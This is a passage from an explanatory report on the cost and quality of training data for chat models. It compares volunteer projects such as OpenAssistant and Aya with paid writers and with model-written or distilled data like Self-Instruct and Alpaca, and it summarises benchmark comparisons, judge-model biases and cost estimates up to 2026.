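In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had OpenAI's GPT-3 write the instructions as well as the answers. They and their labmates first wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one example of carrying it out. Their software then picked eight instructions at random, usually six written by people and two written earlier by GPT-3, and put them in a numbered list. GPT-3 continued the list with new instructions.

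GPT-3 next wrote an example for each new instruction. For most tasks, it wrote any input the task needed and then the answer. For classification tasks, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, it generated the label first and then an input to fit. When it wrote the input first for these tasks, the inputs tended to fit the same label. For example, the sentences it wrote for a grammar-checking task were usually correct.

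The software then kept a new instruction only if its similarity to every existing one was below 0.7 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. It also removed exact duplicates, examples with the same input but different answers, and instructions that mentioned images or graphs. It added the remaining tasks to the pool for the next round.

Wang and colleagues obtained 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples for about $600. One of them checked a random sample of 200. In that sample, 92 percent of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58 percent of the answers were acceptable, and 54 percent of the examples were valid in every part. If the sample was typical, each fully valid example cost about 1.3 cents.

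These data were synthetic but not distilled, because GPT-3 wrote them for its own training. Wang and colleagues also had a stronger OpenAI model rewrite all the answers. Training GPT-3 on this distilled version improved its results by 10 percent.

For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford gave the same 175 tasks to a stronger model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which could already follow instructions well. It wrote 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500, or under one cent each. The team then trained a small Meta model on them in three hours for less than another $100. According to the project's code page, *stanford alpaca*, requesting 20 instructions at once greatly reduced the cost. The team also requested only one example per instruction.

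The prices were low partly because the answers were short. In the Self-Instruct data, the average answer had 19 words. OpenAI charged $0.02 per 1,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), so $600 bought about 30 million tokens, or 360 per example. Most of these must have been in the sample tasks in each prompt and in text that the software discarded.

### The cost of 10,000 usable answers

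For a fairer comparison, suppose a project needs 10,000 answers of about 300 words each, all good enough for supervised fine-tuning. Volunteers work in OpenAssistant's 45-task conversation trees, paid writers produce single prompts and answers, and a model writes drafts, which software then filters. Kilcher and colleagues did not publish how long OpenAssistant's tasks took, so the times in the table are assumptions.

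| Assumption | Volunteers | Paid writers | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a prompt or user reply | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | None |
| Writing an answer | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | None |
| Reviews | 3 per message: 2 minutes for an answer, 1 for other messages | 1 per answer: 3 minutes | 3 minutes each for a sample of 800 answers |
| Rankings | 9 per tree: 2 minutes each | None | None |
| Organising the work | 720 hours, plus $600 for hosting | 20 percent on top of wages | 40 hours to design and test prompts |
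| Value of an hour in 2023 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Value of an hour in late 2026 | $50 | $50 | $50 |

The 2023 rate is an assumption, slightly above the 8 to 16 dollars that the Drafty researchers paid for simpler work that year. The 2026 rate is the median of 3,262 advertised rates across 49 platforms in *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), from the job board AITraining.jobs. It covers specialists as well as general writers.

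In the volunteer case, a tree of nine messages takes 96 minutes to write, 45 to review and 18 to rank. That is 159 minutes for six answers, or 26.5 minutes per answer. The project needs about 1,667 trees, or 75,000 tasks, which take volunteers about 4,420 hours.

The estimate of 720 hours for organisers is based on 12 weeks of collection, with 20 hours a week for moderation and 40 for coordination and software. Volunteers would write 10,000 answers in under two weeks at OpenAssistant's early pace, or in about 100 days at its later pace if the share of assistant replies stayed the same. The $600 covers three months of hosting for the collection website, but not a public chatbot.

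The paid writers need 20 minutes per answer, including the prompt and the review, or 3,333 hours in total. The extra 20 percent covers their managers' time and the platform's fees.

The 2023 calculation assumes that each machine-written draft uses 500 tokens of instructions and examples and 400 tokens of answer. At $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, a draft costs 1.8 cents. If the software keeps half of the drafts, close to the share of valid examples in Self-Instruct, 10,000 answers require 20,000 drafts, which cost $360.

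Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers pay for those tokens too, so the 2026 calculation assumes 2,000 output tokens per draft. OpenAI's mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026), so each draft costs 2.1 cents and 20,000 drafts cost $420. This estimate is likely too high, because far more than 50 percent of a current model's answers to ordinary questions would probably be usable.

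| Total for 10,000 answers | Volunteers | Paid writers | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of human work | 5,140 | 3,330, plus management | 80 |
| Cash in 2023 | $600 | $80,000 | $1,960 |
| Cash in late 2026 | $600 | $200,000 | $4,420 |
| Cash and donated time in 2023 | $103,000 | $80,000 | $1,960 |
| Cash and donated time in late 2026 | $257,000 | $200,000 | $4,420 |

Volunteers cost the least money but take the most time. They spend longer per answer than the paid writers because they do extra reviews and rankings. The rankings take 500 of the volunteer hours and give the project about 5,000 ranked pairs for training a reward model.

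OpenAssistant's experience suggests that organisers may not find moderators and coordinators who will work for nothing. If a project pays them and only the annotators volunteer, the 2026 cash cost rises from $600 to $36,600, or $3.66 an answer. This is still less than a fifth of the cost of paid writers.

Valuing donated time at $50 an hour measures what it would cost to replace the volunteers, not what they give up, which may be nothing for someone who enjoys the work. The figure is still useful for measuring the work a project wastes when it uses people's time badly. OpenAssistant collected about three unanswered prompts for every four assistant replies. At that rate, this project's volunteers would spend another 620 hours writing and reviewing prompts that nobody answers.

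The volunteer total also depends on which replies count as usable. OpenAssistant's team kept only the highest-ranked replies for its 70-billion-parameter model. Keeping only the better reply from each pair would double the annotators' time to about 8,830 hours.

These estimates depend most on the assumption that each answer takes 15 minutes. If each takes an hour, the volunteers and organisers together need about 12,600 hours and paid writers cost $650,000 at the 2026 rate, while the cost of using the model hardly changes.

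### Why token prices matter less than checking

Token costs vary widely but are small in every case. Under the same assumptions, 20,000 drafts would cost $1,680 from GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, both of which Willison lists at $8 for input and $40 for output. They would cost $21 from the smallest models, such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, at $0.10 and $0.50. OpenAI also lists a set of rates at half its standard prices.

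Willison warns that prices per token can mislead, because models use very different numbers of tokens for the same problem. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has the same prices as GPT-6.2 Sol. The testing company Artificial Analysis reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model wrote 150 million tokens on a standard set of tests, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models. A developer would therefore pay about 1.7 times as much for its output as for a typical model's at the same price per token.

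Prices are also falling fast. Chinese companies cut theirs by as much as 99 percent in six months, according to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026). Further cuts would barely affect the comparison, since people's time makes up about nine tenths of the $4,420 cost of the model-written answers. Having people check all 10,000 answers instead of 800 would take 500 hours and cost $25,000.

### Experts, rare languages and new preferences

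Answers that need an expert cost more under every option. In October 2026, recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to condensed matter physicists and up to $120 to software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

Those are prominent offers, and typical rates are lower. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median hourly rates that platforms advertised in the four weeks to 4 December 2026. The platform medians ranged from $20 to $141 in law and from $37 to $180 in medicine and nursing. Programming jobs had a median advertised rate of $60 an hour, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026). Platforms may fill few of the highest-paid jobs they advertise.

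Suppose a lawyer takes an hour to write each answer and a second lawyer takes 15 minutes to check it. At $141 an hour plus 20 percent for management, 10,000 answers cost about $2.1 million. With the same 20 percent added, they cost $6 million at $400 an hour and $300,000 at $20 an hour. A volunteer project would need 12,500 hours of lawyers' time, or 1,250 lawyers giving ten hours each.

A model can draft the legal answers for a few hundred dollars, but if a lawyer has to spend 15 minutes checking each one, the checking costs $423,000 at the $141 rate. With checking included, the model costs about a fifth as much as paid writers, compared with about a forty-fifth for ordinary answers. The gap narrows further if the lawyers have to correct many of the drafts.

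Machine-written answers may also be worse in languages that are rare in the text a model learned from. Wang and colleagues warned that their method might work best on tasks that were common in that text, and worse on unusual ones. A model trained on little Wolof may write it poorly, and a developer who can't read Wolof won't be able to tell.

Suppose only one draft in ten is usable, so that 10,000 good answers require 100,000 drafts. The drafts would cost about $2,100 in tokens, but a speaker who spent three minutes on each would need 5,000 hours to find the good ones. Writing and checking 10,000 answers from scratch would take 3,333 hours. Under these assumptions, people save time by writing the answers themselves if fewer than about 15 percent of the drafts are usable.

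Money may not solve the problem quickly either. AITraining.jobs' listing *Bilingual German Generalist Expert* offered $48 to $52 an hour, close to the overall median. But German has tens of millions of speakers, many of whom also know English, so this rate is a poor guide to the cost of finding writers in a small language. Aya's volunteers had a personal reason to write in such languages, which makes small languages one of the better cases for unpaid work.

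New preferences have to come from people, because a model can only predict what they would choose. If three people compare each of 10,000 pairs of answers and take two minutes per comparison, the work takes 1,000 hours and costs $60,000 at the 2026 rate, including management. A mid-priced model could judge the same pairs for a few hundred dollars at most. Its judgments would be useful for checking whether an answer followed the requested format, but not for learning what Kenyan teenagers find patronising if nobody had asked them before.

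### What the price per answer leaves out

Developers need permission to use distilled data. Taori and colleagues barred commercial use of Alpaca, partly because OpenAI's terms at the time prohibited using text-davinci-003's output to develop models that competed with OpenAI, and partly because the Meta model they had fine-tuned had a non-commercial licence. OpenAssistant was a rival to ChatGPT, so $500 worth of OpenAI's answers would have been a legal liability for it. Its volunteers' conversations came with a permissive licence.

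Developers can now avoid some of these restrictions by copying a model with open weights, which anyone can download. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only one other model (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot promised to release the full weights by 4 November. An open-weight licence may still carry conditions, and developers who run such a large model themselves have to pay for the hardware.

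A model that learns from another model's answers also learns its habits and mistakes. Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca's answers were usually shorter than ChatGPT's because it learned from text-davinci-003, which wrote short answers. Alpaca also named Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital, although the capital has been Dodoma since 1974. That error could have come from either the training examples or the underlying Meta model, and developers often cannot tell which. Wang and colleagues worried that repeated rounds of generation could amplify a model's social biases.

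Human writers make mistakes too, like the Aya contributor who misunderstood what a prompt was. But different people tend to make different mistakes, while a single model can repeat the same one thousands of times. Using answers from several models or checking facts against a reliable source reduces this risk but costs more. Volunteers who paste in ChatGPT's answers bring its errors and the licensing problem into a dataset that is supposed to be free of both.

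Distillation also requires a stronger model to copy, so not every developer could have relied on it. Alpaca's $500 went toward answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and did not include what OpenAI had spent on the human demonstrations and rankings behind its models.

Developers can make some training data without a stronger model. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) started with existing web documents. A model trained on a small set of examples wrote an instruction that each document could answer, then selected the best pairs for further training. For a document on pruning roses, for example, the model might write a request for pruning advice. The answer was still human-written, but its author had never agreed to help train an assistant.

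### Where human-written answers now stand

Developers who published their training methods in 2025 generally used models to write most of the answers. They used people's work for starting examples, prompts, checks and difficult cases.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described one such method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers began with thousands of worked solutions, many of them from an earlier model, which human annotators tidied up. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software could check, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known answer or running tests on a program. They used the improved model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples and kept the correct ones. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks.

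Software can check a sum without human judgment, so training on answers that software can check needs fewer demonstrations and rankings. This training is less useful for a request such as "help me write to my estranged brother", which has no single correct answer. DeepSeek prepared much of its data for such open-ended tasks by having a model write the answers and people verify them.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar division of work. A model wrote the initial reasoning examples, and human annotators assessed its answers to problems it repeatedly failed to solve. Alibaba trained its smaller models largely by distillation from its larger ones, which took about a tenth of the computing time of the full training procedure.

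Open projects still used volunteer data. In *Tülu 3* (2024), Lambert, Morrison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI published a mixture of 939,344 examples for supervised fine-tuning. About 11 percent were from volunteer projects, with 7,132 from OpenAssistant and 100,000 from Aya. The institute used almost the same mixture for OLMo 2, which it described in a January 2025 paper.

The institute wanted Olmo 3, released in November 2025, to reason at length before answering. OpenAssistant's volunteers had not written out such reasoning, so the team reused prompts from the older collections and had models write new responses. To create preference data, the team paired an answer from a strong model with one from a much weaker model and treated the strong model's answer as better. This produced many comparisons without anyone having to rank the answers.

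Companies were still hiring many people in 2026. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe workers who label data, rank models' answers and look for harmful behaviour. They add that managers and clients often decide which values those workers should apply. On 5 December, AITraining.jobs listed 4,968 open roles. Writing was one of its categories, along with evaluating answers, testing safety, coding and building the simulated environments in which models practise tasks.

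Demand has also moved towards specialists. Experts now make up 30 percent of the participants on Prolific, according to PYMNTS. The Drafty researchers recruited general workers there in 2023. Job listings show what work companies still consider worth paying people for, but not how much of the experts' work goes into training and how much into testing. A new volunteer project that asked for general answers in English would compete with a model that writes drafts for about two cents each. Nurses who volunteered to check medical answers would be donating work for which platforms typically advertise at least $37 an hour.

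## How models trained on volunteer data compared with the alternatives

Researchers can compare two training datasets fairly by fine-tuning the same base model on each and giving the resulting models the same tests. In such comparisons from 2023, OpenAssistant's data produced better chatbots than several much larger synthetic datasets, but worse ones than the best distilled data of the time. It did little to improve the models' factual knowledge or mathematics. These results are out of date because current models write far better synthetic answers than the models of 2023 did.

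### OpenAssistant's own tests

Kilcher and colleagues compared some of their fine-tuned models with untuned base models. The table's first column of scores is the average of seven standard tests of reading, science and common sense. The chat rating is an Elo score, as in chess, based on another language model's choices between pairs of answers. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 percent of the comparisons. The last two columns give scores from 0 to 1 on OpenAI's general set of tests and on a set of programming problems.

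| Model | Seven tests | Chat rating | OpenAI tests | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, base | 60.33 | – | – | – |
| Pythia 12B, fine-tuned | 60.28 | 997 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Falcon 40B, base | 72.29 | – | – | – |
| Falcon 40B, volunteers' top-ranked conversations only | 74.04 | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Falcon 40B, mixture of datasets | 74.40 | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA 65B, base | 67.24 | – | – | – |
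| LLaMA 30B, fine-tuned | 68.03 | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA 30B, with reinforcement learning | 68.51 | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| ChatGPT | – | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

Kilcher and colleagues write that models trained on the volunteers' data consistently outperformed their base models. This is nearly true, but the Pythia model scored 0.05 points below its base. The fine-tuned LLaMA model beat a base model twice its size, which is impressive, but the difference in size makes it harder to tell what the data contributed. Falcon is the cleanest comparison because it was fine-tuned on the volunteers' conversations alone, and it gained 1.75 points.

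The Falcon mixture contained about 88,000 examples, a third from OpenAssistant and 30 percent distilled from OpenAI's models. The rest were answers by Databricks employees, school mathematics problems and questions about Wikipedia text. The model trained on the mixture did better on OpenAI's tests and on programming than the model trained on the volunteers' data alone, but its chat rating was 139 points lower. The team kept the two best replies to each message for the mixture and only the best one for the volunteer-only model, so the added datasets may not account for the whole difference.

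The chat rating is a doubtful measure of ability. It ranks the Falcon model fine-tuned only on volunteer data above ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT solved eight times as many of the programming problems. Kilcher and colleagues suggested that automatic tests might be unsuitable for language models, or that different datasets might teach different skills. They also mentioned users' reports, which they called anecdotal, that OpenAssistant's models sounded less robotic than commercial ones.

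### A small volunteer dataset against larger ones

In *QLoRA* (2023), Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models on eight datasets. Their method compresses the base model to four bits per parameter and trains only a small set of added parameters, so a 65-billion-parameter model fits on one 48-gigabyte graphics card. They used only the top-ranked reply at each level of OpenAssistant's conversation trees, which left 9,209 examples. They called the models trained on these examples Guanaco.

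The table gives results for the 13-billion-parameter models. For the chat score, GPT-4 gave each model's answers to 80 prompts marks out of ten. The score is those marks as a percentage of ChatGPT's, with a margin of error of about five points. The knowledge score is the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Training data | Source of the answers | Examples in the dataset | Chat score | Knowledge score |
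|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 46.9 |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 9,209 | 90.4 | 46.4 |
| Alpaca | An OpenAI model | 51,942 | 69.4 | 47.8 |
| Unnatural Instructions | An OpenAI model | 240,670 | 60.5 | 48.1 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 82,612 | 49.1 | 33.3 |
| FLAN v2 | Academic datasets | Over 15 million | 47.0 | 51.4 |

The volunteers' examples mainly taught Guanaco how to converse. It finished 21 points ahead of the Alpaca model in chat after training on less than a fifth as many examples, but its knowledge score was slightly lower than the untuned model's. Training on FLAN v2, a set of academic tasks rewritten as instructions, gave the best knowledge score and the worst chat score.

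The choice of dataset mattered more than its size. When Dettmers and colleagues tripled the training examples from 50,000 to 150,000 for three of the larger datasets, the average knowledge score rose only from 39.3 to 40.0. FLAN v2 averaged almost ten points more than the weakest of the three. The researchers did not repeat this experiment with chat scores.

One of the training settings may have favoured OpenAssistant, because the researchers cut off answers at 512 tokens for the volunteers' replies but at 128 for most other datasets. Most of Alpaca's answers fit within 128 tokens, but the models trained on the other datasets had fewer long answers to learn from. Guanaco also had obvious weaknesses, such as telling a user that 1833 is a prime number, although it is divisible by 3, and refusing to reverse the words in a sentence.

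### Better distilled data

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) made a broader comparison, fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on each of 12 datasets, including 34,795 examples from OpenAssistant. The table shows some of the results. The chat score is the percentage of 805 comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had written Alpaca's answers.

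| Training data | Examples | Knowledge | Mathematics | Questions in 11 languages | Programming | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – |
| OpenAssistant | 34,795 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| Dolly (Databricks employees) | 15,011 | 45.6 | 18.0 | 46.5 | 31.0 | 13.7 |
| Alpaca | 52,002 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
| Alpaca with GPT-4's answers | 52,002 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
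| ShareGPT | 168,864 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Human mixture | about 250,000 | 50.2 | 38.5 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Human and GPT mixture | about 491,000 | 49.3 | 40.5 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

OpenAssistant had the third-highest average of the 12 datasets. It scored below ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had shared online, mostly with ChatGPT, and narrowly below the version of Alpaca with GPT-4's answers. Synthetic data could improve quickly. Alpaca's chat score rose from 21.9 to 63.1 when a stronger model wrote the answers, and no one had to recruit writers. OpenAssistant may have had a slight advantage in the chat test, because 188 of the 805 instructions came from its own evaluation set.

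OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote in 35 languages, yet their data lowered the model's score on questions in 11 languages by almost ten points. Wang and colleagues saw similar drops with most datasets and suggested that the models had lost some of their multilingual ability because few of the training examples were in languages other than English. The style of the answers could also be responsible, because the test measures overlap with a short reference answer and a chatty reply can lose marks even if it is correct.

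Wang and colleagues' conclusion that human-written datasets were lacking fits academic collections better than volunteers' conversations. They based it on a large improvement in chat results when three distilled datasets were added to a mixture of four human-written ones. Of the 250,000 examples in the human-written mixture, 200,000 came from academic collections with short answers, and only 14 percent came from OpenAssistant's volunteers. A model trained on the volunteers' data alone scored 58.1 in chat, well above the 35.0 for the human-written mixture and slightly above the score with the distilled data added.

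The volunteers' data also made models much less likely to write toxic text. On a test designed to provoke hateful statements about different groups, the untuned 13-billion-parameter model produced toxic text 83 percent of the time. Training on OpenAssistant's data reduced this to 5 percent, and training on Dolly only to 79 percent. People wrote both datasets, so the difference may come from OpenAssistant's detailed rules on safe replies. Distilled data reduced the rate further, to 1 percent with the GPT-4 version of Alpaca and 3 percent with ShareGPT. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate was 39 percent after training on OpenAssistant's data and below 6 percent after training on either distilled dataset.

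### How a model judge can bias the results

GPT-4 assigned most of the chat scores above. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between a model's score and the number of different tokens in its answers, so a linear fit on this number alone would account for 92 percent of the variation in scores. More capable models also tend to write fuller answers, so the scores probably reflect more than variety and length. Still, OpenAssistant's answers were on average more than three times as long as Alpaca's, which could explain part of its lead in both studies.

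GPT-4's preferences can be misleading. In one comparison, it gave a 7-billion-parameter model trained partly on distilled data a higher score than a 65-billion-parameter model trained on the human mixture, 48.6 to 43.4, but human judges found the larger model's answers acceptable more often.

GPT-4 also tended to give higher scores to whichever answer came first. Dettmers and colleagues reported that the 65-billion-parameter Alpaca model scored 78 percent of ChatGPT's marks when its answers came first and 63 percent when they came second. They corrected for this by averaging the scores from the two orders. Averaging could not remove GPT-4's apparent bias towards its own answers, which it rated at 1348, compared with 1176 from human judges. If distilled answers resemble GPT-4's, the same bias could raise the scores of models trained on them.

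The human judges' ratings support part of the Guanaco result. On the 80 prompts, the judges rated the 33- and 65-billion-parameter Guanaco models above ChatGPT. They did not rate the Alpaca models, so their ratings do not confirm that volunteer data beat Alpaca's data. On 953 prompts from OpenAssistant, GPT-4 rated ChatGPT slightly above the best Guanaco model.

Human judges are also an imperfect standard. Dettmers and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.42 among the human judges and 0.25 between GPT-4 and the human majority. The researchers also disagreed with one another about many of the answers when they compared ChatGPT with the largest Guanaco model.

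### Why the volunteers' rankings helped less than OpenAI's

Reinforcement learning brought mixed results for OpenAssistant, whose rankings were supposed to give it a further advantage because most open datasets had none. It raised the LLaMA model's chat rating by 89 points, equivalent to winning about 62 percent of comparisons with the earlier version, but the model's programming score fell from 0.20 to 0.15. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledged that they had not matched the uniform and significant improvements reported for InstructGPT.

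They suggested that this was at least partly because the volunteers had ranked one another's answers, whereas OpenAI's annotators had ranked a model's answers. A reward model trained on the volunteers' rankings learns to tell good human replies from bad ones, but is then used to score replies written by a language model.

Volunteers' replies and the assistant's own replies can fail in different ways. If one volunteer answers a tax question carefully and another dashes off two lines full of typos, a reward model trained on many such pairs can learn that typos and haste are bad signs. Two replies from the assistant might both be fluent and neatly laid out, and differ only in that one invents a tax rule. The reward model was trained on few pairs like this, so it may score the reply with the invented rule higher.

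Reinforcement learning can make such mistakes worse, because it repeatedly pushes the assistant towards whatever scores well. OpenAssistant's developers limited this with a penalty for moving too far from the supervised fine-tuned model. In simplified form, each reply y to a prompt x received this score:

score = r(x, y) − β × log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) )

Here r is the reward model's score, p is the probability that the current assistant writes the reply, p₀ is the probability that the fine-tuned model would have written it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the assistant is ten times as likely as the fine-tuned model to write a reply, the penalty is about 2.3β. The penalty keeps the assistant close to the fine-tuned model, but it doesn't train the reward model on machine-written mistakes.

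The team's test of its reward models could also have missed the problem. It measured how often a reward model picked the better reply from pairs it had not seen, but volunteers had written those replies too. A high score would therefore be weak evidence that the model could judge the assistant's replies well.

The Guanaco results also suggest that the rankings contributed little through reinforcement learning. Dettmers and colleagues gave the 33-billion-parameter Guanaco model, which was trained without reinforcement learning, a chat score of 97.8. OpenAssistant's own model of that size, which was trained with it, scored 94.9. The margins of error overlap, and the two teams used different training methods. Guanaco still benefited from the rankings, because the researchers used them to choose the best replies for training.

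The mismatch remains a hypothesis, because OpenAI also had different annotators, prompts and models. To test it, a team could train one reward model on rankings of human replies and another on the same people's rankings of the assistant's replies, then use each to train a copy of the same assistant. Kilcher and colleagues planned to collect rankings of their own models' answers for this purpose.

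### Aya's training tests

Aya's volunteers supplied only a small part of the data for the model that Cohere For AI trained. In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned mT5, a 13-billion-parameter model already trained on text in 101 languages, on 203 million examples. About 199,500 of these came from the volunteers' dataset. Most of the others were either machine-translated or templated, meaning that software had inserted items from existing datasets into ready-made instructions.

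The team trained the model three times on 25 million examples, with different proportions of each source, shown as percentages in the first three rows of the table. The results are on different scales, so they can be compared only within a row.

| | More human data | More translated data | More templated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' dataset | 25 | 10 | 20 |
| Translated data, some of it synthetic | 45 | 70 | 30 |
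| Templated data | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Result: unfamiliar tasks | 73.9 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Result: translating into English | 25.1 | 29.1 | 25.0 |
| Result: translating from English | 18.9 | 19.0 | 18.6 |
| Result: summarising | 22.2 | 22.0 | 23.2 |
| Result: answering questions | 77.9 | 77.8 | 78.8 |

Üstün and colleagues write that giving more weight to the human data commonly led to the lowest average performance, but their published scores support this only weakly. The model trained this way came last on three of the four unfamiliar tasks, by less than one point each time, and did not come last in any other row of results.

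The test is a poor measure of the volunteers' contribution for another reason. To make 199,500 examples fill a quarter of the training, the team had to show the model each one about 31 times. Even the version with the least human data repeated each example more than 12 times. Üstün and colleagues blamed the disappointing result on this repetition rather than the quality of the examples. The experiment shows that a small dataset works poorly as a large share of training, but it doesn't show what the model would have learned from several million different human examples.

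The team also compared two versions on open-ended requests, where natural human writing might help most. The version with more translated data won 47 percent of the comparisons, and the version with more templated data won 31 percent. The team did not report a result for the version with more human data.

A second experiment is more favourable to the volunteers' data. The team added templated data first, then translated data, and finally the volunteers' dataset. Each addition improved the model's open-ended answers, as judged by GPT-4. The volunteers' examples therefore added something that more than 200 million other examples had not, though the order may matter, since the last source added has the least left to improve.

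Neither experiment isolates the effect of synthetic data. The team had Cohere's Command model answer about 62,000 English prompts, then translated the results into 93 languages. In every version, these synthetic examples belonged to the translated category, so a good result for that category could come from Command's answers, the translations of human-written examples, or both.

Machine translation also introduces errors. Singh and colleagues cite a question that asked which is a species of fish, "Bleak or Weary". The software translated "Bleak" as the Spanish word for "discouraged", which made the question unanswerable. Professional annotators who evaluated the Aya model complained of repetition, strange word choices and grammatical mistakes, especially in Russian and Serbian. Üstün and colleagues suspected that errors in the translated training data caused much of this.

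### Pasted answers and other faults

An unknown share of OpenAssistant's human data came from ChatGPT, despite the team's bans and phrase searches. Someone could easily have escaped the phrase search by deleting the telltale sentence before pasting the rest. The team also looked for mentions of a September 2021 knowledge cutoff and relied on volunteers to vote down generic answers. Kilcher and colleagues warned that later users of the data might need to do more filtering.

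These pasted answers make every comparison between OpenAssistant and distilled data less clear, because the volunteers' dataset is partly distilled too. When asked for the time, Guanaco replied that "as an AI language model" it had no access to real-time information, which sounds very much like ChatGPT. The phrase could have come from pasted answers, or from volunteers following the project's instruction to remind users who asked about risky subjects that a language model can be wrong.

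Moderation removed many of the worst messages. Kilcher and colleagues used a toxicity detector to score the messages that volunteers or moderators had rejected and those they had kept. The average score for sexually explicit content was 1.39 percent for rejected messages and 0.18 percent for kept ones. The score for rejected messages is still low because people rejected most of them for other reasons, such as mistakes or poor grammar, which the detector can't find.

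Formatting errors can be easier to fix than factual errors. The Aya contributor with 3,684 entries left out the instruction to continue each passage. Such examples train a model to continue text, which it already did before fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues note that a line such as "Complete the following partial extract of text" would have made the entries more suitable. A developer who knows which entries are affected could add that line to all of them with a short program, whereas thousands of answers with different factual errors would each have to be checked separately.

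Aya's volunteers approved of about 81 percent of the new volunteer-written pairs they reviewed, compared with about 50 percent of those from xP3, an older templated collection. They may have favoured work by fellow volunteers, and approval doesn't measure how much a model learns from the data.

### Human and synthetic data after 2023

As models improved, their answers became better training material than human ones, even on some tasks with known solutions. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) found that models trained on answers by GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 consistently did better than the same models trained on human-written answers.

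The paper proposes familiarity as the explanation and measures it by perplexity. Calculating perplexity means averaging the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave each token of an answer, reversing the sign and taking the exponential. If the model gave every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Lower values mean that the text was more predictable to the model. Machine-written answers had significantly lower perplexity than human ones, so the student model may have had to adjust its style less and could learn more of the content. But machine-written answers may also explain their steps more fully, which could help whether or not the style is familiar.

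The comparison is closer for preferences. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) tested how often language models' judgments matched recorded human preferences in a sample of 1,000 cases. When it scored the answers, the largest Llama 3.1 model matched the human preferences 79 percent of the time on summaries, 74 percent on helpfulness and 82 percent on harmlessness. When it chose directly between two answers, it matched them 73, 68 and 60 percent of the time. A developer can therefore change the quality of synthetic preferences considerably by changing only how the model gives its judgment.

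People often disagree with each other too, so a match of 74 percent is not necessarily poor. In the Aya model's evaluation, two human judges agreed in 65 to 77 percent of cases, depending on the language and task, and GPT-4 agreed with human judges in 70 to 77 percent. These figures show that a single volunteer's ranking is a noisy standard, but because they come from different material, they don't show that models now judge helpfulness as well as people do.

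The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that human preferences have high noise and low bias, while synthetic preferences have low noise and high bias. Noise shrinks when several people judge the same pair of answers. If each person picks the better answer 70 percent of the time and they make their mistakes independently, a majority of three is right 78 percent of the time. Repeating the question doesn't reduce bias in this way, because a model that always rates longer answers higher will do so every time. OpenAssistant merged several rankings, which was a sound way to reduce noise but could not remove a bias that most of the volunteers shared.

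The same textbook recommends that beginners try AI feedback first, mainly because it is much cheaper, and says larger projects will probably add human feedback later. It notes that researchers have not fully established where AI feedback works better. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends AI feedback for well-defined tasks with objective measures of success, and human feedback for values and subjective situations. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) adds that people have trouble judging complex work in areas where AI already surpasses them. Asking volunteers to rank two advanced mathematical proofs, for example, would now be a poor use of their time.

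The case for new volunteer writing is weakest for general answers in English. Distilled data had overtaken OpenAssistant's on most tests by the end of 2023, and the models that write such data have improved greatly since. Human data is more useful where a model makes systematic errors or where the aim is to learn what a particular group wants. Aya's Telugu volunteers, for example, included as many Sathakams as they could find. These are poems in a traditional form that Telugu children learn at school, and chatbots that could translate into Telugu had little or no understanding of it. Such examples would barely affect an average score across 101 languages, so a developer would need Telugu readers to find out whether the model had learned the form.

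## Later projects that obtain unpaid data in other ways

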